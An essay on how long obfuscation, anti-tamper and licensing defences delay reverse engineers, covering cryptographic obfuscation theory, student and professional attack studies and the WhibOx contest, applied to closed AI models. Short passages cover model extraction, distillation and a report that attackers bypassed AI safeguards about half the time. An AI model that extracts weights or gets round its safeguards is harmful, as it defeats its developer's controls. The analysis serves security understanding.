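# How long complexity and obfuscation have protected software from reverse engineering, and what this implies for closed AI models

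## What software protection does and how its duration is measured

Software protection means building defences into a program to make it hard for its users to find out how it works, change it or use it without paying. *Software Protection* (Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues, 2011) traces the practice to mostly weak licence checks in computer games. It has since spread to films, electricity meters and medical records. These defences are meant to hinder reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions from the product itself, without its design documents or source code. Some reverse engineers want a free copy, some want a competitor's algorithm, and some are looking for security flaws.

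Companies that sell access to AI models also depend on secrecy, and many keep their best models on their own servers and sell only the answers. Software makers have been hiding the workings of their products for decades, and how long each attempt lasted is partly on record, so their experience is an obvious basis for estimating how long an AI company's secrets might last. The comparison is only partly valid because, unlike someone who buys a program, someone who buys access to a hosted model does not receive a copy of it.

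### From source code to machine code

A programmer writes source code as text, with names and comments that explain what each part is for. A compiler translates that text into machine code, which is a series of numbers that the processor carries out as instructions, such as loading a value, comparing it with another, or jumping to a different instruction if it is larger. The processor doesn't need the names and comments, so the compiler leaves most of them out. Buyers usually get only the machine code.

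Some software ships in a more readable form. Java programs are distributed as bytecode, an intermediate code that another program executes and that has to keep much descriptive information. JavaScript reaches the browser as source code. Collberg, Thomborson and Low (1998) studied obfuscation in *Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs* largely because Java bytecode was so easy to turn back into source.

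A reverse engineer can read a program's code without running it, which is called static analysis, or run the program and watch what it does, which is called dynamic analysis. For static analysis, a disassembler lists the machine instructions in readable form, and a decompiler tries to rebuild something like the source code. For dynamic analysis, engineers often use a debugger, which can halt the program at any point and show what is in memory. Dynamic analysis often reveals information that cannot be found by reading the code. For example, a program may store a message in encrypted form, but it has to decrypt the message before using it, and a debugger can then show the decrypted text.

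Here is a tiny invented program, in simplified code, that allows a text editor to run for a 30-day trial:

```
days = read_days_used()
if days > 30:
    show_trial_over()
else:
    open_editor()
```

An attacker who wants to use a paid editor without paying is interested in only one comparison in its code. A University of Edinburgh lecture illustrates this attack with a program that stops working after a certain date. The attacker replaces the date test with the constant "false", and the program keeps working after that date.

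### What the protections do

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. Collberg and colleagues require only that the new version have the same observable behaviour, meaning what the user experiences. It may be slower or larger. An obfuscated trial check could look like this:

```
a = f1()
s = 4
while s != 0:
    if s == 4:
        s = 7 if (a * (a + 1)) % 2 == 0 else 2
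    elif s == 7:
        s = 9 if a - 17 > 13 else 1
    elif s == 2:
        a = a + 5
        s = 9
    elif s == 9:
        f2()
        s = 0
    elif s == 1:
        f3()
        s = 0
```

Renaming has replaced `read_days_used` with `f1`, and no tool can recover the old name because the information is gone. Control-flow flattening has cut the program into numbered pieces and put them in a loop. The variable `s` holds the number of the piece that runs next, so a reader has to follow `s` to recover the order. The line with `a * (a + 1)` contains an opaque predicate, a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance and the reader has to work out. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even and the remainder after division by 2 is always 0. Piece 2 therefore never runs and is there to waste the reader's time. The number 30 no longer appears either,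 because the obfuscator has rewritten `a > 30` as the equivalent `a - 17 > 13`.

None of this would delay an expert for long, and an automatic tool could defeat the parity trick immediately. Collberg and colleagues therefore built stronger predicates that depend on whether two pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) refer to the same location, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

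The remaining techniques go beyond rearranging the code. Packing compresses or encrypts the program on disk and adds a small routine that restores it at start-up. This prevents an attacker from reading the code in the file, but the restored code has to sit in memory while it runs, and an attacker can capture it there. Virtualization translates parts of the program into the instructions of an invented processor and adds an interpreter that carries them out. Ordinary disassemblers cannot decode these instructions, so the attacker must first learn what each one means. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023), by Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, explains that protection tools also vary the instruction format, which limits how much of this knowledge carries over to the next product.

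Anti-debugging code detects a debugger or keeps it from attaching. Integrity checks detect changes to the code. The program computes a checksum, a number derived from all the bytes in a stretch of code, and compares it with the expected value. If somebody has edited the trial comparison, the two numbers differ, and the program can refuse to run, produce wrong results or report to the vendor. Both kinds of check are called anti-tamper.

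In online activation, the program sends the vendor's server an identifier for the machine it runs on. The server looks up the purchase and returns a licence that works only on that machine. Denuvo, a commercial protection for PC games, relies on this kind of activation. According to *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, an analysis by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, binding software to one machine works only if users cannot fake the machine's identity and find it hard to patch the code that does the checking.

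Vendors combine these techniques because each blocks only some methods of attack, and attackers will use whichever methods remain. In the trial program, a checksum protects the comparison, obfuscation hides the checksum, and anti-debugging makes it harder to observe the comparison or the checksum as it runs.

### One attacker is enough

All these defences run on the attacker's own machine. Researchers call such an opponent a man-at-the-end attacker, in contrast to a man in the middle, who intercepts messages between two other parties. A man-at-the-end attacker can pause the program, copy its memory, replace the operating system and repeat these steps as often as they like.

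De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2024) hold in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* that practical protections cannot give complete security against such an attacker, who always succeeds with enough time and resources. Most of the field shares this view. Some cryptographic forms of obfuscation do have mathematical guarantees, but they slow programs by orders of magnitude. In *Automatic selection of protections to mitigate risks against software applications*, Canavese, Regano and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the attacker will eventually succeed. They set the defender the more modest aim of delaying the attacker for a chosen period without slowing the program more than its users will tolerate. The assumption doesn't specify how long that delay lasts, which could be a week or ten years.

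A vendor defends against many attackers at once and loses when the first one succeeds. If a game sells a million copies and one buyer in 200,000 has the skill and patience to defeat its protection, five buyers can do it. The rest need no skill. They can use a crack, which is an altered copy with the protection removed or disabled, or a bypass, which leaves the protection in place but gives it false information. Biddle and colleagues call a system with this weakness "break-once, break everywhere". They define a strong system as one where what an attacker learns from one copy is useless on any other.

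Cheating in online games gives some idea of how far the people who benefit from broken software protection outnumber those who break it. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied 80 websites that sell ready-made cheat software and estimated that they had 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month. The range is wide because the estimate relies on web traffic and standard assumptions about how many visitors to a shop buy something, but even the lower end is far more than the number of people who could plausibly write such software.

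### Why a hosted model is different

In 1998, Collberg and colleagues wrote that the most secure way to protect a program is to sell its services instead of the program itself, with customers connecting to the vendor's computer and paying for each use. The drawback was that the program would have performed much worse over the networks of the time than on the customer's own machine.

A hosted AI model works this way. The developer mainly wants to hide the model's weights, the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, determine what it does. Customers reach the model through an API, an interface that takes their inputs and returns outputs, and the weights never leave the developer's servers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one where text goes in, a hidden procedure handles it, and text comes out.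 The procedure may involve several models, with other processing before and after them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, so the customer again has full control of the machine.

A rival can learn about an AI model without having a copy of it, because its outputs carry information about the system that produced them. The 1998 account, in which a rival who never touches the program cannot reverse engineer it, is therefore too strong for AI models. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or a close functional copy, from its answers to queries. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model has its own weights and may work differently inside, but it can pick up some of the same abilities. Weights can also be stolen or leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the publication of weights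 irreversible because they cannot be taken back, and the same is true of stolen or leaked weights.

### Four measures

Time to first break is the time from a protection's release to its first public defeat. It doesn't count breaks that a team keeps private, so it is an upper limit on how long the secret actually held.

The time until a protection is first broken is a separate measure from the time until ordinary users can benefit from the break, which can be much longer. If a researcher defeats a games console with laboratory equipment, its owners at home still have to wait until somebody turns the method into a download. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2020) similarly divides the attacker's work into finding an attack that works, carrying it out by hand, and automating it so that it scales. A defence may make an attack much harder to scale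 even if it does little to stop attackers from finding it.

The effort an attack takes can be measured in hours, in money or in the price that buyers pay for the result. In the market that Collins and colleagues studied, cheats rented for between $10 and $240 a month. Researchers would prefer to predict the effort from the code itself. Collberg and colleagues proposed three criteria to weigh against the overhead a transformation adds: potency (how much it confuses a human reader), resilience (how well it withstands automatic tools) and stealth (how well it blends in with the code around it). Researchers adopted the terms but never agreed on how to measure them, and *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) still disputed their definitions 27 years later. De Sutter and colleagues reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation and its analysis and found only 20 that reported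 experiments with people. Dates and prices are crude measures of strength, but they come from real attackers.

Renewability is the defender's ability to replace a broken protection after the product has shipped. Abrath and colleagues built a system in which a server keeps sending new versions of parts of a program to the copies in use, so that attackers have to keep repeating their search. This works only for programs that are always online. Hardware protection is much harder to renew, because a flaw in a chip that customers already own is very hard, perhaps impossible, to repair. A protection that is broken every month but replaced the next day may serve its owner better than one that lasts two years and then fails permanently.

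How long a protection must last depends on the secret. Basile and colleagues mention a key for broadcasting a live event, which has to stay secret for five minutes, and a master key, which must never leak. Abrath and colleagues count even a broken protection as successful if it delayed the break long enough for the provider to make a healthy profit.

### Two ways to misread the record

Products that nobody has broken have no end date, but leaving them out can make the average protection time too low. Suppose vendors release five protected products on the same day, and after 24 months attackers have broken three of them, at 2, 4 and 6 months. The average for those three is 4 months. The other two have lasted at least 24 months each, so the average for all five is at least (2 + 4 + 6 + 24 + 24) / 5 = 12 months. The median is more reliable here because it doesn't depend on how much longer the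 last two last. It is 6 months, since three of the five were broken by then.

Release dates usually differ, which complicates the calculation. If a sixth product came out three months ago and its protection is still unbroken, it provides evidence about survival past month 2 but not month 4. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each product only for as long as it has been observed. Five of the six products survive month 2. The new product then drops out of the count, three of the remaining four survive month 4, and two of the remaining three survive month 6. Multiplying the fractions, 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3, gives an estimated 42% that outlast six months.

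The other mistake has the opposite effect. It overstates protection by counting products that nobody attacked as successfully defended. If ten products have equally poor protection, and attackers break four of them within a month but ignore the other six, the survival rate after two years is 60%, even though every product that was attacked fell almost at once. The Kaplan–Meier estimate does not correct this, because it counts two years without an attack as two years of successful defence.

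A long period without a reported break means little unless there is some sign that capable people tried, such as a prize, a popular product or a known group of attackers. Biddle and colleagues describe what looks like an example. The digital rights management (DRM) systems of their day, which set technical limits on who could use or copy a digital work, typically went unbroken for months to years, but they protected material of little interest that was also available without protection. The one system that protected valuable content, the DVD's, was broken soon after storage and bandwidth had grown enough to make copying films practical. Breaks may also go unreported because of contracts. Basile and colleagues report that most protection vendors' licences forbid customers to publish reverse-engineering results.

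### Three things an AI developer may want to keep

"How long will a closed model stay closed?" runs together three kinds of control, which can end at different times and for different reasons.

One is the secrecy of the weights, which is similar to the secrecy of a key or an algorithm inside a program. It ends when somebody else has the weights or a sufficiently exact reconstruction of them.

Another is exclusive capability, which means being the only one to offer a model that can do certain things. A developer can lose this even if nobody steals its weights, through distillation or because a rival independently trains an equally good model. The nearest case in ordinary software is a competitor who writes a program that does the same job without seeing the original code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag of advanced open-weight models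 behind the best closed ones at only several months. That figure measures how long an advantage lasts, not how long attackers need to obtain the weights.

The last is enforcement of the developer's rules about what the model will do. As with the trial check, the user wants forbidden behaviour from the system and may have no interest in how it works inside. A user can get past a hosted model's rules with well-chosen inputs alone, while the weights stay secret and the capabilities stay exclusive. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers bypassed safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The developer of a hosted model can respond with a new safeguard for every customer at once, so the protection is easier to renew than it ever was for most software vendors. This advantage lasts only while no one else has the weights,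 since anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove the rules.

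## What theory says can be hidden in a program

For many encryption schemes, cryptographers can prove that breaking the scheme would mean solving a mathematical problem that has resisted decades of attempts. Ordinary software protection has no such proofs. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares it to the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and adds that attackers regularly break such protection. Theorists have studied since 2001 whether a program could be protected as well as modern encryption protects data. The strongest version is impossible for programs in general, and the best substitute is too slow to use.

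### The virtual black box

Ideally, having an obfuscated program's code would give a user no advantage over someone who can only run it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues formally defined this ideal, which they call a virtual black box, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001).

An obfuscator O takes a program P and produces O(P), which must compute the same function and may be only moderately larger and slower. The security condition compares two people. The attacker A holds O(P). The simulator S has no code and can only send inputs to P and read the answers. Both try to settle the same yes-or-no question about P, such as whether a stored key begins with a 1. O is a virtual black-box obfuscator if, for every efficient A, there is an efficient S that does practically as well:

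```
| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1]  −  Pr[S with queries to P = 1] |  ≤  ε
```

Here ε shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the program grows, so the gap is effectively zero for large programs. Barak and colleagues limit the definition to yes-or-no questions because this is the weakest version they consider, so proving it impossible also rules out the stronger ones. The most demanding versions fail immediately because anyone who holds O(P) can hand over a working copy of the program, which is often impossible for someone who can only query it.

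Such an obfuscator would be valuable. Barak and colleagues give the example of someone who invents a fast factoring algorithm and could then sell a code-breaking program that uses it without revealing the algorithm. They also recall that Diffie and Hellman, in their original paper on public-key encryption, suggested creating a public-key scheme by making an encryption program so confusing that nobody could work out how to reverse it.

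### Two programs that defeat every obfuscator

The proof that no obfuscator can do this for all programs uses two small programs. Both contain the same two secret random numbers, ALPHA and BETA, each of, say, 128 bits.

```
program C(x):
    if x == ALPHA: return BETA
    else: return 0

program D(p):
    if p(ALPHA) == BETA: return 1
    else: return 0
```

C is like a password check that returns BETA when given the right password. D takes another program as input, runs it on ALPHA and reports whether the result is BETA.

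Suppose someone can only query the two programs. Each guess at ALPHA has one chance in 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) of being right, so in practice C will always return 0. To get a 1 from D, they would have to submit a program that returns BETA when given ALPHA, which is just as unlikely without knowing the secrets. They would not notice if someone replaced C with a program that always returns 0.

Someone who has the code of both programs can give C to D as input. D runs C on ALPHA, gets BETA and returns 1. If D is given the dummy instead of C, it returns 0.

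Obfuscation doesn't prevent this. Any obfuscated version of C must still return BETA when it receives ALPHA, because an obfuscator may not change what a program does. D only has to run C, and the attacker doesn't have to understand either program. The attacker therefore learns whether C is real or a dummy, which no realistic number of queries would reveal, so the virtual black-box condition fails.

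A vendor might sell only one program, so Barak and colleagues join C and D into one, with an extra input bit that selects which half runs. The attacker sets the bit each way to get two programs again, then feeds one to the other. Cryptographers usually use circuits, which are fixed-size networks of logic gates, for such proofs. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, and the obfuscated C may be too big to fit into D. Barak and colleagues therefore use a version of D that works through the other circuit one gate at a time on encrypted values. With this version, an attacker can rebuild the entire original source code from any program that does the same job.

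The theorem rules out a general method of obfuscation, even one that has unlimited time, needs to hide only a single bit, or may produce a program that is occasionally wrong. Barak and colleagues also construct artificial encryption schemes that are secure in normal use, but anyone who holds a program that encrypts with the key can recover it. White-box cryptography is encryption code meant to hide its key from someone who can read and run it. The artificial schemes show that no general method can make every secure cipher safe in this form, though particular ciphers could still be safe.

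Barak and colleagues call their own counterexample somewhat contrived, and the theorem leaves open whether obfuscation works for many useful programs. The standard example of a program it does work for is a password check. The program can store a hash of the password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types. Someone who reads the code then has to guess passwords one at a time, just as they would at the login screen. If the hash function behaves ideally, this is virtual black-box obfuscation. It doesn't protect a weak password, because guessing works against a black box too.

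### A weaker promise

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker aim that their proof does not rule out, called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, iO means that nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of the two an obfuscated program was made from. Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan illustrate this in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* with two ways of computing x² − y². One program squares both numbers and subtracts, and the other multiplies x + y by x − y. A reader of the obfuscated program can't tell which method the original used.

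This guarantee covers only pairs of programs, so it leaves unclear what a single obfuscated program hides. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) point out in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* that obfuscation may hide nothing in a program that is already in an obvious standard form. An iO obfuscator can also process the joined version of C and D, but the result will still reveal its secrets, because every program with that behaviour reveals them.

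Goldwasser and Rothblum gave the best argument that iO is still worth having. They showed that efficient iO produces a program that hides as much as any equivalent program the same size as the input. So if an expert could write a version of a program that hid its key, applying iO to the original, padded to the size of that version, would hide the key too.

Designers can also write programs so that the guarantee covers what they want to hide. For example, Garg and colleagues use iO to build witness encryption, in which a program contains a one-bit message and returns it only to someone who enters a correct solution to a puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the program returns nothing for every input, whether the message is 0 or 1. The two versions are therefore equivalent, so after iO nobody can tell them apart, and the message stays secret.

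### From the first candidate to well-studied assumptions

Garg and colleagues published the first candidate for general iO in 2013. They turned a simple circuit into a long product of matrices, then encoded the matrices so that a user could multiply them only in the intended way and test only the final result. They extended this to all circuits by combining it with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. Their security proof depended on a new assumption about the encoding, which they supported by proving that it held in a restricted model that seemed to cover most "natural attacks".

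Cryptanalysts soon found attacks outside that model. *Zeroizing Attacks on Indistinguishability Obfuscation over CLT13* describes one against schemes that use CLT13, an encoding that Garg and colleagues had suggested as a possible basis. The attack recovers the encoding's secret parameters and then the whole hidden program, though still in the randomised matrix form. It breaks almost all the single-input schemes built on CLT13. For years researchers proposed new schemes with new assumptions, several of which were also broken.

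Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, were the first to build iO entirely on problems that cryptographers had studied for other reasons. They needed four assumptions, each of which holds that a certain kind of structured data is too hard to tell from random data:

| Assumption | What an attacker must be unable to tell from random |
|---|---|
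| SXDH (symmetric external Diffie–Hellman) | The number g^(xy), given g^x and g^y, in either of two linked algebraic groups |
| LWE (learning with errors) | The answers to linear equations in secret numbers, with a small error in every answer |
| LPN (learning parity with noise), over large fields | The answers to similar equations, where most are exact and a few contain large errors |
| A pseudorandom generator in NC⁰ | A long string of bits computed from a shorter random one, where each output bit depends on only a few input bits |

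All four must hold even against attackers with far more computing time than the usual definitions allow. LWE also supports lockable obfuscation, which protects programs that, like C, release a message only when given a hidden value. In a 2022 follow-up, Jain, Lin and Sahai removed LWE from the list and replaced SXDH with a similar assumption. Ragavan and colleagues later replaced the pseudorandom generator with a second variant of LPN.

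These constructions all need algebraic groups of a kind that a large quantum computer could break. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, describe the two schemes by Jain, Lin and Sahai as not secure against quantum attack. The alternatives use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, show that if LWE holds, a method for obfuscating pseudorandom functions (keyed functions whose outputs look random) would be enough to obfuscate any program. But nobody has such a method from standard assumptions. Branco and colleagues report that every current lattice-based candidate relies on new assumptions, many of them already broken.

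Such proofs may also have limits. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) considers falsifiable assumptions, which a referee could test by setting an attacker a challenge. It argues that, if a further assumption holds, no proof of a certain form can base witness encryption on a falsifiable assumption unless that falsifiable assumption is false.

### The cost, and what AI has changed

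Buterin puts the running time of the best-founded obfuscation schemes at more than λ¹⁰ steps. Here λ is the security parameter, usually 100 or 120, and an attack should take about 2^λ steps. With λ = 100, the running time is more than 10²⁰ steps, or more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. Buterin's second post, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), estimates that a real run would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

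Diamond iO, a lattice-based scheme by Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), is much faster but relies on less tested assumptions. Most recent schemes first build functional encryption, where a key lets its holder learn one function of the encrypted data and nothing else, and then convert it into iO. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park estimate that Diamond iO makes this conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. The conversion now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time, so further gains have to come from the functional encryption. Buterin considers the scheme still infeasible but perhaps only a few optimizations away from some uses.

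According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, the newsletter of a cryptography podcast, the Machina iO project's working code could take over six hours to obfuscate a 4-bit circuit and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A function of four bits has only 16 possible inputs, so anyone could copy it by trying them all. The project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, sets a target of at least 64 bits for 2026. A large AI model has billions of weights, and nothing measured so far comes near that scale.

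These overheads could fall quickly, because AI models now do some of the research. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in July 2026 Ragavan gave GPT-5.6 an open question in quantum cryptography, and Sahai and a colleague separately gave it the same question. They submitted their proofs three hours apart. The question was about encryption that nobody can copy, not obfuscation, but Ragavan and Sahai have both built iO schemes.

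AI has also produced results about the underlying assumptions. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists a proof that the closest vector problem, a basic lattice problem, is hard to approximate even to within a polynomial factor. This is mildly encouraging for lattice cryptography. However, the version of LWE that Jain and colleagues used in 2020 depends on a different lattice problem being hard to approximate even to within much larger factors, which the new proof doesn't cover.

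On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. That assurance doesn't cover the best-founded schemes for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which depend on older kinds of algebraic groups outside those standards.

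Buterin notes that people can still copy an obfuscated program, and this would be true even if iO were efficient and secure. If an AI developer sold an obfuscated model, its weights might stay secret, but every buyer could run it and pass on copies, so the developer would no longer be the only one with that capability.

### What anyone can learn by asking

Virtual black-box obfuscation, if it were possible, would hide the workings of a program in the customer's hands as well as keeping it on the vendor's server does. A hosted program is already a black box, and its owner can also count, charge for and refuse queries. No protection, including hosting, can hide what users can learn from a program's outputs.

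Suppose a delivery company keeps its pricing formula secret and offers an online calculator with four zones and two speeds. A rival asks for all eight prices:

| Zone | Standard | Express |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $9 |
| 2 | $5 | $11 |
| 3 | $7 | $15 |
| 4 | $12 | $26 |

This table does everything the calculator does, so the rival can offer the same service without knowing how the company arrived at the prices. Barak and colleagues make the general point that a function is trivial to obfuscate if it can be learned exactly from queries. The learner's reconstruction is a perfect obfuscation because it contains only what could already be learned from the answers.

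Every extra input bit doubles the size of the table. With 20 bits it has about a million entries, and with 128 bits nobody could ever fill it in. Many functions can be learned without the full table. If a price is a fixed charge plus a weighted sum of 1,000 quantities, 1,001 queries are enough to find the formula exactly: one with every quantity set to zero, and one for each quantity, with that quantity set to 1 and the rest to zero. By contrast, C contains only two secret numbers, but no strategy for finding them through queries does better than guessing.

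It isn't clear where a large AI model falls between these extremes. Its answers are far too numerous to list in a table, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. But a limited number of weights determines all those answers. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits. A reply of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 17,000 bits, so determining arbitrary weights would take at least some 100 million replies, which is a large number but not an impossible one.

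This estimate covers only the information a rival would need, and working out the weights from it could still be infeasible. Barak and colleagues show that if problems such as factoring are hard, even constant-depth threshold circuits, which are essentially shallow neural networks, can compute functions that nobody can learn from queries. No method could then efficiently recover every network from its answers. But those functions are designed to look random to anyone without the key, whereas a language model's answers are full of regularities. The developer also obtained the model by training on examples, which gives some reason to expect that a rival could train another model on its answers.

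A rival may not need to recover a model exactly. Rearranging the units inside a network can leave every answer unchanged, so queries can never show which arrangement the developer has, but a rival doesn't need to know. A copy that is right most of the time may also be good enough to sell. The theorems about exact learning don't cover approximate copies, and people have to find out by experiment how much of a real model they can recover.

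### Why theory gives no dates

Cryptographers can choose the security parameter λ so that an attack on a scheme should take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, provided the assumptions hold. Control-flow flattening and checksums have no equivalent figure. The impossibility theorem shows that no method works for every program, but it doesn't set a time limit. It is compatible with one game staying unbroken for ten years and another being cracked in a day.

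How long a heuristic protection lasts depends on how many capable people attack it, what tools they have, what they stand to gain and how often the vendor changes the code. The definitions include none of these factors. The 2013 iO candidate was proved to resist a broad class of attacks, but the proof gave no basis for estimating how soon somebody would find an attack of another kind. The only estimates of how long commercial protections last come from people who have attacked real code in contests, in experiments or for profit.

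## Experiments and contests in which people and tools attacked protected code

To measure directly how much a protection delays attackers, researchers can either give volunteers the same task with and without the protection and compare their times, or publish protected programs and wait for somebody to break them. The volunteers have mostly been students working on very small programs. The public contests attracted far stronger attackers, who broke most of the entries within a day.

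### Students attacking two lottery programs

Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, tested VarMerge, which packs several variables into one large number. Where the original program stores 3 and 5 separately, the obfuscated one stores 21,474,836,483, which is 5 × 2³² + 3, and extracts each value when it needs it. Someone reading the code has to work out which bits of the number hold which variable.

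The participants were 15 students at the Politecnico di Torino who knew C well but had not taken a course in reverse engineering. Each attacked two small programs, one plain and one obfuscated, and had about 105 minutes for each. In Lotto, a 238-line program, they had to find a winning sequence of numbers hidden in the code. In Lottery, they had to make a 62-line client draw only numbers from 1 to 20 while still satisfying a server whose code they couldn't see. Viticchié and colleagues excluded one student because the recorded times looked like a mistake. The times below include failed attempts.

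| Program | Version | Students who succeeded | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotto | Plain | 6 of 6 | 6.5 minutes |
| Lotto | Obfuscated | 5 of 7 | 56 minutes |
| Lottery | Plain | 3 of 7 | 30 minutes |
| Lottery | Obfuscated | 1 of 7 | 95 minutes |

Obfuscation clearly slowed the students down. Viticchié and colleagues also calculated that it cut the rate of successful attacks about sixfold for both programs, but that figure is uncertain. Only one student broke the obfuscated Lottery, so the ratio for that program depends on how fast that student worked. The time limit also distorts the averages, because a student who ran out of time after 105 minutes might have needed two hours or two weeks.

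It is less clear whether obfuscation stopped anyone. Six of 14 students succeeded against the obfuscated versions, compared with 9 of 13 against the unobfuscated ones. The difference was not statistically significant, which Viticchié and colleagues attribute mainly to the small sample. Within their estimate's margin of error, obfuscation could have had any effect from dividing the odds of success by 80 to raising them by about half.

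With the obfuscated versions, the students also used a debugger more and spent more of their time running the program. This fits the common view that VarMerge hinders static analysis more than dynamic analysis.

Some of the same researchers had earlier run five experiments in which students from four universities worked on decompiled Java programs. Renaming identifiers, one of the simplest obfuscations, blocked more attacks than opaque predicates did. One plausible reason is that a debugger can't recover the original names, but it does show which branch a program takes, so an attacker can often ignore an opaque predicate without solving it.

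This result makes it harder to predict delay from the code itself. Opaque predicates raise a program's score on standard measures of complexity, while renaming barely affects the measures that count branches and paths. Viticchié and colleagues found no evidence in earlier research that such measures correlate significantly with the time an attack takes.

### How professionals work

People who break software for a living rarely agree to take part in experiments, and students are a poor substitute. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) reports on experienced penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. Three security companies, Nagravision, SafeNet and Gemalto, had each built an application and protected it with tools from Aspire, a European research project. The companies then had the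 testers try to defeat the protection.

The applications ranged from about 6,500 lines of code to nearly 340,000, so the largest was more than a thousand times the size of Lotto. One team of testers had to get around the copy protection of a media player, another had to forge a licence key, and the third had to log in to a one-time-password system without valid credentials. The testers would not let anyone monitor their work and supplied only written reports. Seven researchers went through the reports sentence by sentence and attached 459 notes on what the testers were doing and why.

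The testers narrowed their search to a small part of the code instead of trying to understand the whole program. They compared the possible attacks and chose the one that looked easiest. If static analysis looked too hard, they ran the program instead. They looked for behaviour unrelated to the application's purpose, since this often revealed a protection. Sometimes they replaced the functions that a protection relied on with their own versions, or extracted a protected function and ran it separately.

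They also knew the research literature. Their methods included symbolic execution, in which a tool runs a program with unknowns in place of its inputs and a solver works out which values would make the program reach a given point. This quickly defeats simple opaque predicates, such as the parity trick in the obfuscated trial check.

Some of the worst obstacles were ordinary inconveniences rather than protections. One report cited the limits that Android, the phone operating system, placed on network access and file size. Such inconveniences may account for part of the time it takes to break commercial products, and a vendor could easily credit that delay to its obfuscation.

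Ceccato and colleagues asked the testers to describe their activities, the expertise each activity required and the obstacles they met. The testers didn't report how long they spent on each activity, so the study shows how professionals attack protected code, but not how the students' times, measured in minutes, relate to the professionals' times, measured in weeks.

### What the research seldom tests

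The papers that De Sutter and colleagues surveyed lack experiments with people, and only seven of the 571 (1.2%) both proposed a new technique and tested what an opponent might do in response. Most published results therefore measure a new protection only against existing attacks. A real attacker would switch to another route, which may be only slightly harder. De Sutter and colleagues believe that researchers could often test such small changes in attack with little effort.

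Most published research on ordinary software comes from the defending side. Attackers who break commercial products for profit have little reason to publish, so the literature probably understates what they can do. With malware, criminals hide the code and researchers try to read it, so many of the best published attacks on obfuscation come from malware analysis. Many of these methods also work on commercial software, though not all do.

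De Sutter and colleagues left white-box cryptography out of their survey because it is a special-purpose technique, but it has the best public record of attacks, thanks to a contest called WhibOx.

### The 2017 contest

Streaming services and mobile payment apps use white-box programs to hide keys on devices that have no secure hardware. No practical design has been proven secure, so companies have built their own and kept the methods secret. The organisers of the WhibOx contest wanted to test such designs against skilled attackers.

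According to the WhibOx contest's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), designers submitted C source code for programs that encrypted data with AES, the most widely used standard cipher, under a key the designer had chosen. Attackers won by recovering the key. Designers could submit programs from 15 May to 31 August, and attackers had until 24 September. The server published the code immediately, but designers didn't have to explain it or give their names. Nearly 200 people took part, according to *WhibOx 2019*, an announcement from CryptoExperts, the company whose staff had started the contest.

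Attackers broke all 94 programs. *How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation* (Goubin, Paillier and colleagues, 2018) reports 877 separate breaks, or about nine per program. All but 13 of the programs (86%) lasted less than a day, and the best survived for 28 days.

The scoring system makes it possible to work out how long the better programs lasted. A program earned one point for its first day unbroken, two more for its second, three more for its third and so on. After n days it had

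```
1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2
```

points. For the winner this gives 28 × 29 / 2 = 406, which is the score on the final board. The next four scores, 78, 66, 55 and 36, correspond to 12, 11, 10 and 8 days. The winner lasted a little over twice as long as the runner-up but earned more than five times as many points.

An attacker who broke a program received the points it had at that moment, and only the attacker's best break counted. This gave attackers a reason to target the hardest programs. Attackers who thought no one else had a program's key also had a reason to delay submitting it, because it was worth more points each day. Some of the longer survival times may therefore overstate how long the keys stayed secret.

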